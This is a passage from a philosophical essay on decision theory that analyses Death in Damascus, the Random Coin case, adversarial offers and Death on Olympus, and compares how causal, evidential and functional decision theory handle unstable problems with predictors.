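The instability arises even if Death predicts only slightly better than a coin toss. If he predicts correctly with probability *r* in either city, a man who is sure he will stay has credence *r* that Death is in Damascus, so fleeing looks better to him whenever *r* is above 0.5005.

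The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the resulting puzzle. The man can't rationally choose Aleppo, because he would then expect Death to be there and prefer Damascus. He can't rationally choose Damascus for the same reason, yet those are his only options.

### Deliberating to a standstill

Brian Skyrms approached such problems by treating deliberation as a process that takes time. In 1982 he discussed a case of the same form, about a "mean demon", and he developed the theory in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). In his model, the agent calculates the expected utility of each act, treats the result as evidence about what he will do, revises his other credences to match, and calculates again.

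Skyrms allowed different formulas for the revisions but required them all to *seek the good*, meaning that the agent raises his credence that he will perform an act only if that act currently looks better than the status quo. The status quo is his present expectation of how the problem will turn out, averaged over the acts he might perform. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce adopted this requirement.

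Joyce argues for revising by considering the man who is 90% confident of staying and has just calculated that fleeing is worth 899. The man regards himself as rational, meaning that he tends to do what has the highest causal expected utility. Finding that fleeing looks better should therefore make him more confident that he will flee, and so more confident that Death is in Aleppo. The credences he used in the calculation did not take its result into account as evidence. Joyce holds that an agent shouldn't act on an assessment until it includes all the freely available evidence that bears on what his acts would cause. The man must therefore keep revising his credences, without jumping straight to certainty about any act.

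For example, the man might adjust his credences by the Nash dynamics, a commonly used rule that seeks the good. If one act is better than the status quo by *g*, and his credence that he will do it is *P*, he raises that credence by *g*(1 − *P*)/(*k* + *g*), where the constant *k* controls how cautiously he adjusts. At the start, the status quo is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 899 = 179.9, so fleeing is better than the status quo by 719.1. If *k* is 1,000, his credence that he will flee rises by 0.376, from 0.1 to 0.476. Repeating the calculation gives the following results.

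| Round | Credence that he will stay | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 100 | 899 |
| 1 | 0.524 | 476 | 523 |
| 2 | 0.511 | 489 | 510 |
| 3 | 0.506 | 494 | 505 |
| Limit | 0.5005 | 499.5 | 499.5 |

The revisions shrink as the two values converge, and stop when they are equal. Setting 1,000(1 − *d*) equal to 1,000*d* − 1 gives *d* = 1,001/2,000, or 0.5005. At that point the man is in *deliberational equilibrium*, meaning that further reflection on the value of his options no longer changes his credence about what he will choose. In the symmetric version, the equilibrium is exactly one half.

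A less cautious man's credences may swing back and forth. With *k* at 100, his credence that he will stay drops from 0.90 to 0.11 in the first round, rises to 0.89 in the second and falls back to 0.11 in the third. Armendt explains that continuous adjustment avoids these swings in Death in Damascus, and that a man who revises in separate steps will still reach equilibrium if he suitably reduces the size of his adjustments over time.

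At equilibrium, the man thinks it slightly more likely than not that he will stay, but staying and fleeing look equally good to him, so he still has no basis for choosing between them.

### What the undecided man may do

Causal decision theorists disagree more about what the man should do next than about his credences. Khan says that Gibbard and Harper thought CDT is right to leave him undecided, because neither choice is ratifiable. If he supposes he has decided on one city, the other looks better.

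In Skyrms's model, the man has only the two acts to choose from, and he remains undecided if deliberation ends without making him certain of either. Harper argued in 1986 that the man could instead toss a coin or randomise in his head, because a 50–50 mixture of the two acts is ratifiable in the symmetric version. Paul Weirich had already described a case in which this plan would fail, because Death would know that the man was randomising and would ignore the book to hunt him down. Armendt thinks tossing a coin may be a good idea, but warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it.

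Joyce permits the man to go to either city. If he can also randomise with any probabilities he likes, he should match the equilibrium by staying with probability 0.5005, because any other probability would make him want to abandon his method. For example, if he uses a method that makes him stay with probability 0.6, his credence that Death is in Damascus is also 0.6. Staying is then worth 400 and fleeing 599, so he would rather flee outright than randomise. (*Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the same example but mistakenly says that staying would look better.)

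This kind of randomising doesn't help the man escape. *Cheating Death in Damascus* assumes that Death, as a perfect predictor, can foresee how the mental coin will land, although the man can't. The man stays just over half the time and flees the rest of the time, and he always dies. Ahmed's variation, in which the man can buy a coin that even Death can't predict, is a separate problem.

Arntzenius draws a different conclusion from the same model. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, he holds that CDT ultimately determines what the man should believe about his choice, but not which choice is rational. Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007) starts from the maxim, named after the singer Edith Piaf, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He argues that standard EDT violates a version of this maxim and standard CDT does not, though he considers both theories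 unsatisfactory and proposes a new one. In Damascus, the maxim helps explain the appeal of the equilibrium. If the man settles on either city, he can foresee wishing he had chosen the other. At equilibrium he prefers neither city, at least until he finds out which way he is going.

Armendt thinks CDT needs no addition here, because the man faces a tie and choosing between tied options is just picking one. The blog post *Dicing with death* makes the related point that if deliberation can end in indecision, something other than deliberation has to break the tie.

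### Why EDT and FDT agents stay

An agent who follows EDT calculates where Death will be given each act. If he stays, Death will be in Damascus, so staying is worth 0. If he flees, Death will be in Aleppo, so fleeing is worth −1. He stays, because fleeing is worth a dollar less. Growing more confident that he will stay doesn't change his answer. The calculation uses only the probabilities conditional on each act, so it doesn't matter how likely he thinks each act is, provided he rules neither out.

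Death's reliability also doesn't affect the EDT agent's choice, as long as it is the same in both cities. If Death is right 99% of the time, staying is worth 10 and fleeing is worth 9. But a difference in reliability can easily outweigh the fare. If Death is right about 99% of the people who stay but only 98% of those who flee, staying is still worth 10, but fleeing is worth 0.02 × 1,000 − 1 = 19, so the EDT agent flees.

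An FDT agent calculates the same values differently. *Cheating Death in Damascus* suggests imagining that Death makes his forecast by running a copy of the man's decision procedure. When the man considers fleeing, he supposes that his procedure outputs "flee", so he must also suppose that Death's copy does. Death is then in Aleppo, and fleeing is worth −1. If the man instead supposes that the procedure outputs "stay", Death is in Damascus, and staying is worth 0. Death's location depends subjunctively on the procedure's output, even though the man's choice doesn't cause Death to go anywhere.

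*Cheating Death in Damascus* claims that the same reasoning applies if Death has no copy and just looks the man up in the appointment book. If the book reliably lists where people will be, it lists Damascus because the man's procedure outputs "stay". This is harder to accept than the copy example, because Gibbard and Harper specify only that the predictions behind the book are highly reliable, and a forecaster could be reliable without working through anyone's reasoning. FDT's verdict depends on how the predictions were made, whereas EDT's depends only on the correlation.

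In the symmetric version, EDT and FDT agents are indifferent between the cities, and so is a CDT agent at equilibrium. This makes it hard to use Gibbard and Harper's own case to argue for one theory over another. In the asymmetric version, no theory saves the man's life, and the dispute is about whether he should spend a dollar before he dies.

### An EDT agent who gets to know himself

The tickle defence raises a doubt about EDT's verdict. If the man knew himself well enough, his choice might give him no evidence about Death's location, and he would use the same probabilities as a CDT agent. Khan tests this idea with Huttegger's model of deliberation, which makes EDT agree with CDT in Newcomb's problem.

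In the model, the man tracks three numbers: his probability of fleeing, his credence that Death is in Aleppo if he stays, and his credence that Death is in Aleppo if he flees. As he deliberates, he raises the probability of whichever act has the higher expected utility under EDT. He also comes to know himself better, which moves the two conditional credences towards each other. Once they are equal, his choice is no longer evidence of where Death is.

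Khan shows that, with the payoffs used here, the two acts are equally good when the conditional credences add up to 0.999. Staying is better if the sum is higher, and fleeing is better if it is lower. She then considers a version of the process that she finds plausible, in which the two credences move at the same rate and meet at their average. Their sum stays the same throughout, so the man's starting credences determine where he ends up.

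If Death is right 99% of the time in both cities, the credences start at 0.01 and 0.99, which add up to 1. They meet at 0.5, where staying is worth 500 and fleeing is worth 499, so the man becomes certain to stay. If Death is still right about 99% of the people who stay but only 98% of those who flee, the credences start at 0.01 and 0.98 and meet at 0.495. Staying is then worth 495 and fleeing is worth 504, so he becomes certain to flee.

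EDT gave these same answers before any deliberation. In this problem, EDT's ordinary comparison also depends only on the sum of the two credences, which self-knowledge of this kind does not change. In Newcomb's problem, the comparison depends on the difference between the two conditional credences, and such self-knowledge removes that difference.

Khan finds that the deliberating EDT agent will end with the causal theorist's equilibrium only under special conditions. Unless he starts there, the credences must take some less direct route, and the two processes must run at exactly the right relative speeds. She regards this agreement as forced. (Her own example values survival at 10, and she gives the equilibrium probability of fleeing as 0.474. Her payoffs seem to imply about 0.449, but the argument doesn't depend on the figure.)

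The model also leaves the man with strange beliefs. He is certain he will stay, and he thinks Death is as likely to be in Aleppo as in Damascus, although he began by believing that Death foresees where people will be. Huttegger allowed that self-knowledge may not be enough if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does, and Khan sets such cases aside. A Death who can fill in the man's appointment weeks ahead seems to be that kind of predictor. If so, the conditional credences never become equal, but an EDT agent should still stay if Death is equally reliable in both cities.

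### Whether instability is a defect

*Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that CDT does badly on every account of what it recommends. If it gives no verdict, it isn't a general theory of rational action. If it only settles what the man should believe, it doesn't guide his actions. If it permits either city, it sometimes permits him to pay an unnecessary $1 to flee, although he knows that he will die when he gets there.

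The small fare makes this complaint look weaker than it is. If fleeing cost $500, the equilibrium credence in staying would be 0.75, and both acts would be worth 250 under CDT. A man who randomised with those probabilities would pay $500 a quarter of the time and die every time. On Joyce's view, fleeing remains permissible at any fare below $1,000.

Armendt defends CDT against a different objection, from the philosopher Andy Egan, who used another unstable case to argue that CDT endorses acts that the agent confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. Armendt replies that Egan takes the advice CDT gives at one moment and applies it later, after the agent's beliefs have changed. A rational choice should rest on all the agent's relevant beliefs at the time, and CDT's advice applies only to those beliefs. Advice to take an umbrella when rain is forecast isn't bad just because the forecast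 later improves. The man in Damascus is unusual only because his new information comes from his own deliberation. Armendt's reply seems right, and it means that instability by itself doesn't refute CDT. Bales (2020) defends CDT differently in *Intentions and instability*, arguing that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions.

Neither point settles whether the man should be willing to pay. A causal theorist can blame the situation, because the man will regret either choice. Death will be in whichever city he chooses, and the other will be safe. Unlike the agent in Newcomb's problem, he also can't follow a well-informed friend's advice without hearing it. A friend who had read Death's book would tell him to go to the city it didn't name, and he can't work out in advance which that is. He knows only that he will do the opposite of what the friend would advise. On this view,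 CDT correctly implies that he has no good answer, and the confident advice to stay leaves out the fact that Aleppo would be safe if he followed it.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* rejects the claim that the man would have lived if he had gone to the other city. Death knows his mind so well that if he had chosen Aleppo, Death would have been there too. The two sides use different counterfactuals, as they did in Newcomb's problem, so neither can refute the other just by describing what would have happened.

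Regret is also a doubtful guide. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an unstable problem in which an agent may take one of three boxes. A demon who is very good at predicting choices has filled the boxes based on which one it expects her to take.

| | Demon forecast red | Demon forecast green | Demon forecast transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the red box | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take the green box | £130 | £70 | £100 |
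| Take the transparent box | £100 | £100 | £100 |

Someone who expects to take the red box will think that the green one holds more, and someone who expects to take the green box will think that the red one does. If the agent starts with equal credences in the three forecasts and the demon is almost never wrong, CDT deliberation of Skyrms's kind should end with a credence of about two thirds in taking the red box and one third in taking the green one. Each of these two boxes then has an expected value of £110. The transparent box is the only one she could take without regret, but it would earn her just £100. An EDT agent takes the red box and can expect £120, even though she will then believe that she could have had £130. On Joyce's view, the CDT agent may take the green box, and if she does, she can expect £70. It is hard to see why she should risk this when she could have taken £100, and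 her low payoff can't be blamed on a lack of good options.

The post *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* argues that Joyce's method is unstable in a further way. At equilibrium, the man calculates his expected utility as 499.5. But Death always finds him, so his average result is about −0.5, the average loss from travelling half the time. The post then changes the problem slightly. The man now chooses a probability of fleeing, *x*, and a random device determines whether he flees. Death can foresee both *x* and what the device will do. If the man works out where Death would be for each value of *x*, he finds that choosing *x* is worth −*x*. The best choice is 0, so he stays, as FDT recommends. The post concludes that Joyce's version of CDT is an incomplete form of FDT.

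A causal theorist should reject the step in which the man lets Death's location vary with the number he is considering. Joyce says the man should first revise his credence about where Death is, then use that same credence to compare all his acts. The post anticipates this objection and replies that letting the man revise at all already compromises the causal approach. That reply goes too far, because learning from his inclinations where Death probably is differs from supposing that he could move Death by choosing otherwise.

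The gap between 499.5 and −0.5 is more troubling. The post describes an "Average Death", who can foresee how likely the man is to flee but not what he will do. Against that opponent, the man would survive about half the time, and 499.5 would be an accurate forecast of his average result. A CDT agent who faces a perfect Death therefore values his options as though he faced Average Death. He can consistently do this while knowing that he will die, because CDT's expected utility was never meant to forecast how well he will do. But it is then harder to explain why he should pay money on the basis of that valuation.

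A causal theorist can't save the dollar by adding a rule that ties go to the cheaper option, because knowing the rule would remove the tie. A man who knew that he followed it would be certain of staying, so his credence would leave the equilibrium and fleeing would again look better by 999. Something he can't foresee has to break the tie, and if his credences are accurate, he will go to Aleppo almost half the time.

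## Random Coin: whether to pay to become unpredictable

In Death in Damascus the man dies whatever he does, so a bad choice costs him at most a dollar. Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) adds an option that might save his life. A merchant sells the man a coin toss that Death can't foresee. If he lets the toss decide where he goes, he has a 50% chance of avoiding Death.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* calls its version of the case Random Coin. The man values his life at $1,000, and he can now stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free. The merchant's coin costs $1 and lands heads with probability 0.5. Suppose he goes to Aleppo on heads and stays in Damascus on tails. Death could foresee whether the man would buy the coin, but not how it would land. If the man doesn't buy it, Death has foreseen which city he will choose.

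### Randomness that Death can foresee

*Cheating Death in Damascus* calls the mental coin of the earlier problem, whose outcome Death could foresee, pseudo-random. The man can detect no pattern in it beyond how often it lands heads, but a better-informed observer can. Similarly, the numbers from a computer's random-number generator look patternless to the user, but anyone who knows the program and its starting value can calculate them in advance. The merchant's coin is truly indeterministic, so Death cannot calculate how it will land.

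The man has a credence of 0.5 in heads with either coin, but the coins differ in how their results correlate with Death's location. If the mental coin sends him to Aleppo, Death is in Aleppo, but if the merchant's coin sends him there, Death could be in either city.

### What the coin is worth

The payoffs depend on where Death is and, if the man buys the coin, on how it lands.

| | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails |
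|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Go to Aleppo | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the coin | 999 | −1 | −1 | 999 |

An EDT agent expects to die if he chooses either city himself, so each city is worth 0. If he buys the coin, he has an even chance of survival wherever Death is, so buying it is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499. He buys it, and he would pay any price below $500.

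An FDT agent calculates the same three values. As before, he expects to meet Death in whichever city his decision procedure outputs. If it outputs "buy the coin", Death foresaw only the purchase, so Death doesn't know which city to wait in.

Under CDT, the man uses his credence *d* that Death is in Damascus to evaluate all three acts.

- Stay: 1,000(1 − *d*)
- Go to Aleppo: 1,000*d*
- Buy the coin: 0.5 × 1,000(1 − *d*) + 0.5 × 1,000*d* − 1 = 499

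The values of the two cities always add up to 1,000, so at least one is worth 500 or more. The coin beats staying in Damascus only if *d* is above 0.501, and beats going to Aleppo only if *d* is below 0.499. Since *d* can't be both, a CDT agent never buys the coin. Ahmed proved the same result for any fee above zero.

Neither city causally dominates the coin. If Death is in Damascus and the coin sends the agent away, buying it is far better than staying. A CDT agent therefore can't reject the coin by dominance, as he rejects taking one box in Newcomb's problem. He rejects it because, whatever he believes about Death's location, one of the cities looks at least a dollar better than the coin.

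*Cheating Death in Damascus* treats refusing to pay for the coin as an obvious mistake and suggests that even committed causal theorists probably wouldn't refuse if they were really in Damascus.

### Certain death valued as an even chance

A man who refuses the coin is certain that he will die. At the deliberational equilibrium he still values each city at 500, as though he had an even chance of living, and this does not contradict his certainty.

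At equilibrium he thinks that he and Death are either both in Damascus or both in Aleppo, each with probability 0.5. He dies in both cases. To evaluate staying, a CDT agent imagines himself in Damascus in each case, holding Death's location fixed. In the first case he still dies. In the second Death is in Aleppo, so he lives. His credence that he would live if he were to stay is therefore 0.5, although his credence that he will live, given that he does stay, is 0.

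These two credences are the same for the coin because how it lands isn't correlated with Death's location, so holding that location fixed makes no difference. The 499 is therefore an accurate forecast of how buyers do on average, but the 500 is too high for anyone who refuses. If 1,000 men refuse the coin, they all die, whereas if they all buy it, about 500 live, at a cost of $2 for each life saved.

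A causal theorist can again reply that expected utility isn't meant as a forecast. But in Newcomb's problem he could at least name an act, taking both boxes, that would have made every one-boxer $1,000 richer. Here he can only tell those who refused the coin that each of them would have lived by going to the other city.

### Could Death know so much?

Lu's *On Dicing with Death* (2018), an undergraduate dissertation from the London School of Economics, is one of the few extended defences of CDT against Ahmed's case. Lu accepts Ahmed's calculation but denies that buying the coin is rational.

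Lu's simplest argument is that the man shouldn't pay for unpredictability he can get for free. William Harper thought that an undecided CDT agent becomes a chance device himself, settling on each city with probability one half. If Death can't foresee the result, the man already has an even chance of survival, and paying the merchant would waste money. Lu adds that the man could also toss one of his own coins.

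This is right if Death can't foresee what an undecided man will do. Random Coin stipulates that he can, so Lu needs a reason to reject the stipulation and asks how Death makes his forecasts. If Death fits statistical models to the man's past behaviour, Lu objects that the man has never met Death before, so his habits are a poor guide to what he will do now. Even someone who has gone to Aleppo every Monday may change his plans after meeting Death. If Death instead simulates the man's thinking, Lu replies that the simulation would stop at the equilibrium, where neither city is better. The man doesn't know what he will do next, and Lu thinks a perfect copy of his deliberation wouldn't reveal it either.

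The second objection assumes too quickly that nobody can foresee what the man can't. Something has to break the tie, and a sufficiently detailed simulation would include it. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of an agent that is a deterministic computer program. Anyone with its source code can work out everything it will do, including how it breaks ties. They add that some agents who follow CDT might break every tie alphabetically, in which case a forecaster would need to simulate very little.

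The objection to CDT also depends little on Death being a perfect predictor. Suppose he is right with probability *r* when the man chooses a city himself. Each city is then worth 1,000(1 − *r*) under EDT, so buying the coin is better whenever *r* is above 0.501. CDT recommends refusing the coin at every value of *r*. Forecasters a little better than chance certainly exist. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in people's moves. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

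### Two penalty kicks

Lu also argues that we want to buy the coin only because we confuse two situations. In the first, a footballer faces a goalkeeper who has saved 99% of penalties by watching the kicker's muscles and face. She has a gadget that randomises the direction of her kick at the last moment without weakening it, but leaves a small scar on her hand. She should use it, and CDT also recommends this, because the goalkeeper has not yet made his prediction and randomising deprives him of the information he needs to make it.

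In the second kick, the goalkeeper is just as successful, but he makes his prediction when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu says that the gadget would now give her a scar and no benefit. Random Coin resembles the second kick because Death wrote his appointment book weeks ago, so the man should not pay the dollar.

The second case supports CDT less than Lu thinks. If this goalkeeper stops 99% of shots with his eyes closed, about one in a hundred players who pick a side will score, compared with about half of those who use the gadget. It is hard to see why a player who believed this would not use the gadget. People who share Lu's intuition may not believe that anyone could save penalties in that way. Lu anticipates this doubt and answers that Death's powers are just as incredible. Perhaps they are, but then the intuition reflects our disbelief in the goalkeeper and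 is weak evidence about what to do if he exists.

Lu finally concedes that CDT agents will do badly in Ahmed's case, and compares it to meeting a demon who punishes people for deliberating as causal theorists. On this view, the man is unlucky and no theory is to blame. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, similarly denies that the riches of EDT agents in Newcomb problems vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't generalise. But the comparison with the demon is unfair to Ahmed, because the demon penalises people just for using a theory, which would make any theory do badly, whereas Death doesn't care which theory the man follows. The merchant will sell the coin to anybody, and a CDT agent dies because he doesn't buy it.

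### When indecision doesn't help

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replied to Ahmed in a blog post with the same title, *Dicing with death*. He argues that the result depends on whether Death can foresee the coin and whether Death can foresee what breaks the tie for a CDT agent who stays undecided. If survival is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1, Schwarz's four combinations give these average results.

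| What Death can foresee | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-breaker | 500 | 499 |
| Only the coin | 500 | 0 |
| Only the tie-breaker | 0 | 499 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Schwarz counts the first two rows against EDT. That is generous to CDT, because an EDT agent who could leave his choice to an unforeseeable tie-breaker would value doing so at 500 and would do it too. CDT does better only if the CDT agent's deliberation can end in indecision but the EDT agent can't choose to remain undecided.

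Random Coin belongs in the third row. Schwarz questions whether CDT recommends indecision here at all. In Skyrms's model, the undecided man's status quo would be worth 500. But if Death can foresee how the tie will break, an undecided man is certain to die, so Schwarz thinks his present state is worth 0. On his view, CDT permits none of the man's options, including staying undecided. He can't remain undecided because staying, leaving and buying the coin all look better than that. He can't settle on either city, and he can't settle on the coin because, once he is sure he will buy it, he sees that going straight to Aleppo would give him the same even chance for a dollar less.

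Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. He imagines that choosing the coin means losing both arms. Some people would still choose it under EDT, because an even chance of living without arms is better than certain death. But if you are confident that you will choose the coin, Death cannot predict where you will end up, so you could walk to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep your arms. Schwarz suggests that people favour the coin because they can see that both cities are bad choices and assume that some option must be rational.

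The example makes refusing more attractive, but it has the same weakness as the case for two-boxing. Someone who follows this reasoning and walks to Aleppo will find Death there, because Death foresaw that he would walk. His estimate of his chances would have been right only if he had been the sort of person who pays.

Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, presents a harder variant without a coin. Death is right 60% of the time about people who decide on a city and always right about people who stay undecided, so deciding on either city gives the man a 40% chance of survival and staying undecided gives him none. It seems obvious that he should pick a city, but choosing either one makes the other look better. Schwarz considers four responses without settling on one: every option is forbidden, decision theory gives no answer, it is indeterminate what is permitted, or we need a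 backup rule.

In a comment on the post, Gallow warns against treating indecision as one more option. If it were an option with a value of 0, the equilibrium would give it no probability and divide the man's credence equally between the cities. The theory would then both require him to be undecided and forbid it. Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't an option, but maintains that a theory that lets deliberation end in indecision must account for the harm indecision can do.

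### An offer that loses money

By refusing the coin, the man keeps his dollar but loses his chance of survival. Oesterheld and Conitzer use a similar structure to make a CDT agent hand over money. In their *Adversarial Offer*, a seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would *not* buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer knows all this and has no source of randomness that the seller can't predict.

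Whichever box he buys contains the money with probability 0.25, so his expected gain is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An agent who follows EDT or FDT buys neither box.

A CDT agent reasons from his credences about what the seller has already done. Box 1 is empty only if she predicted that he would buy box 1, and box 2 is empty only if she predicted that he would buy box 2. She can't have predicted both, so at least one box has a probability of 0.5 or less of being empty. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so he buys it. After paying, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty, and values it at 75 cents. The web page *Death in Damascus* describes a scheme that exploits a similar change of mind. A CDT agent buys a ticket, comes to think it worthless and sells it back for a cent, so the other party gains $0.99.

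The seller can turn the expected loss into a certain one by adding an earlier step. She makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that for $0.20 she won't offer them. He can't commit on Monday to declining on Tuesday, so if he knows he follows CDT, he expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

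### Replies to the offer

A causal theorist might deny that anyone could predict him well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT agent will still pay a dollar for a box that he thinks is at least 50% likely to be full, and the seller will make about 5 cents per sale on average.

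Tossing a coin that the seller can't predict would earn a CDT agent $0.50 on average if she can do nothing about it, but he never strictly prefers this to taking the box that looks better. At most he is indifferent when the boxes look equally good, just as the man in Damascus has no reason to pay for the merchant's coin. The seller can also watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing a coin then *causes* the money to disappear, so a CDT agent avoids it and becomes predictable again.

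Another reply is that everyone's preferences change over time in these problems, as a CDT agent's preference about being bound to take one box does in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this change is defensible, because the agent can't influence the box after the forecast. But nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday and the buyer learns nothing new. His view changes only because CDT treats a choice he is making now differently from one he expects to make later. This change seems to be the most damaging feature of the case, though the simpler version with a single choice doesn't depend on it.

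In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends buying a box. He thinks Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that a CDT agent acts on the credences he had before he started deliberating, a view Schwarz says he has never seen anyone defend. If the agent must maximise expected utility at the moment of choice, he can't buy box 1, because by then he expects the money to be in box 2. He can't buy box 2 or decline either. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday. If she can foresee it, there is no equilibrium. Schwarz thinks declining is then intuitively better than buying, but he would understand someone who said that rationality doesn't settle the choice.

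His reply shows that CDT doesn't recommend a loss, but not that it recommends walking away, which is obviously the sensible act. CDT gives no advice to a buyer who can't randomise and faces a good predictor.

Schwarz finds a case by Gallow more puzzling, because the costly act in it is stable. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, C for A). A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a $100 debt in the third.

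Suppose the agent has taken box A. If he expects to keep it, he thinks it is empty and B holds $100. If he expects to swap, he thinks A holds the debt and B is empty. Either way, he thinks B is worth $100 more than A, so a CDT agent pays $60 to swap and ends up with an empty box, $60 poorer. An EDT agent keeps his first box and breaks even. Schwarz's defence is that the set-up favours EDT agents, as Newcomb's problem does, because the first box an EDT agent takes is empty, while the first box a CDT agent takes holds a debt. That is a fair but limited defence, since here he can't say, as he did about the seller's offer, that CDT never endorsed the act that loses money.

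### Revisions that buy the coin

*Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes in a note that some other version of CDT might recommend buying the coin. Several proposed versions might do so, though not all of them succeed.

Schwarz's backup rule is the smallest change. When deliberation has no stable end point, the agent compares possible final states by how good each would look to an agent in that state. A man set on Aleppo expects to find Death there, so that state is worth 0, and so is being set on Damascus. Being set on the coin is worth 499, so he buys it. But EDT gives the three acts these same values. The rule therefore makes CDT give the same values as EDT whenever CDT would otherwise give no verdict, and a causal theorist would have to explain why news about Death's location matters only in those cases.

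According to Gallow, an act may be a sign that the world is good, or a sign that the act itself is in a position to make the world better, and only the second counts in its favour. Going to Aleppo is a sign that Death is there, and so that staying would have been 1,000 better and buying the coin 499 better. Buying the coin is a sign only that choosing either city would have been $1 better. By this standard, buying the coin is clearly the better choice. Two-boxing also remains the right choice in Newcomb's problem, because it always makes the agent $1,000 richer than one-boxing would have.

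But the same standard seems to give the wrong answer about the seller's boxes. Someone who buys a box learns that he would have been $0.25 better off, on average, if he had declined. Someone who declines learns that the seller probably expected him to decline and filled both boxes. If her mistakes are evenly spread, buying one would have gained him about $1.63 on average. The standard therefore favors buying, because buying brings better news about what the act achieves, even though it loses money on average.

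Risk aversion might explain why people want the coin. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) applies it to the Frustrater, a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells that resembles the seller's offer. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If a reliable predictor expected her to take one of the boxes, the other box contains $100. If he expected her to take the envelope, each box contains $50. Ordinary CDT never recommends the envelope, because the expected values of the two boxes average $50 whatever she believes.

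Solomon uses a theory by Lara Buchak that gives less weight to gains an agent isn't sure to get. In his example, the agent weights each gain by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. Suppose her credence is 0.5 that the predictor expected her to take the envelope, and 0.25 for each box. A box is then worth 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25, which is less than the envelope's 40, so a risk-averse CDT agent may take the envelope. But if she becomes confident enough that the predictor expected her to take the envelope, she will value a box more highly again.

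Risk aversion doesn't help justify buying the merchant's coin, because the coin is itself a gamble, whereas the envelope guarantees $40. If the man is equally confident of finding Death in each city, squaring the probabilities makes each city worth 1,000 × 0.5² = 250 and the coin worth −1 + 1,000 × 0.5² = 249. Any other way of weighting the risk would also leave the coin a dollar worse.

A different kind of caution supports buying the coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that someone facing a predictor may have no single credence about what the predictor has done. He might consider a range of credences and judge each act by its lowest expected utility in that range. Suppose the man in Damascus has credences from 0.1 to 0.9 that Death is there. Staying and going to Aleppo are each worth 100 at worst, while the coin is worth 499 throughout the range, so he buys it. By the same rule, he refuses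 the seller's boxes and still takes both of Newcomb's.

This version of CDT gets all three cases right by its own standards, but for a reason that has little to do with prediction. Suppose Death chose a city by a method unknown to the man and unconnected with him. If the man's credences had the same range, he would pay almost $400 for the coin, even though it would no longer protect him from anything. *Cheating Death in Damascus* recommends the coin because Death can foresee a choice but not the toss, whereas the worst-case rule would recommend it even if Death could foresee neither.

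Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a "policy" version of CDT, on which the agent does whatever he would have wanted to commit himself to before his first decision. An agent who follows it refuses to pay on Monday, but it is no different from ordinary CDT when there is only one decision to make. It has an odd consequence in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor examines him on Friday, and he chooses between the boxes on Saturday. He should take one box, because on Thursday he would have wanted to commit himself to it. If he had no decision to make about a peppermint, his first decision would come after the forecast, and he should take both boxes.

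A causal theorist who adopts Gallow's theory or the worst-case rule can therefore buy the coin and still take both of Newcomb's boxes. In Death on Olympus, however, the act that *Cheating Death in Damascus* favours is worse than both alternatives wherever Death is. The worst-case rule cannot recommend that act, because it never recommends a causally dominated one.

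## Death on Olympus: choosing an option that causal reasoning rules out

Causal theorists might be able to answer Random Coin with a revised version of CDT that recommends buying the coin. Levinstein and Soares therefore included a further case in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death on Olympus, and they think this case defeats CDT however it handles unstable problems.

In Death on Olympus, the man can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Death, still a perfect predictor, has already forecast where he will be. If he goes anywhere else, he becomes immortal, which is worth $1,000 to him. If he dies on Olympus, he gets to talk to the gods afterwards, which is worth $1,501. After subtracting the cost of the climb, dying on Olympus is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

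| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Both cities causally dominate Olympus, because wherever Death is, the man does better in either city than on the mountain. If Death is in one of the cities, going to that city is $1 better than climbing Olympus, and going to the other city is $1,001 better. If Death is on Olympus, going to either city is $500 better.

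### No belief makes the climb look good

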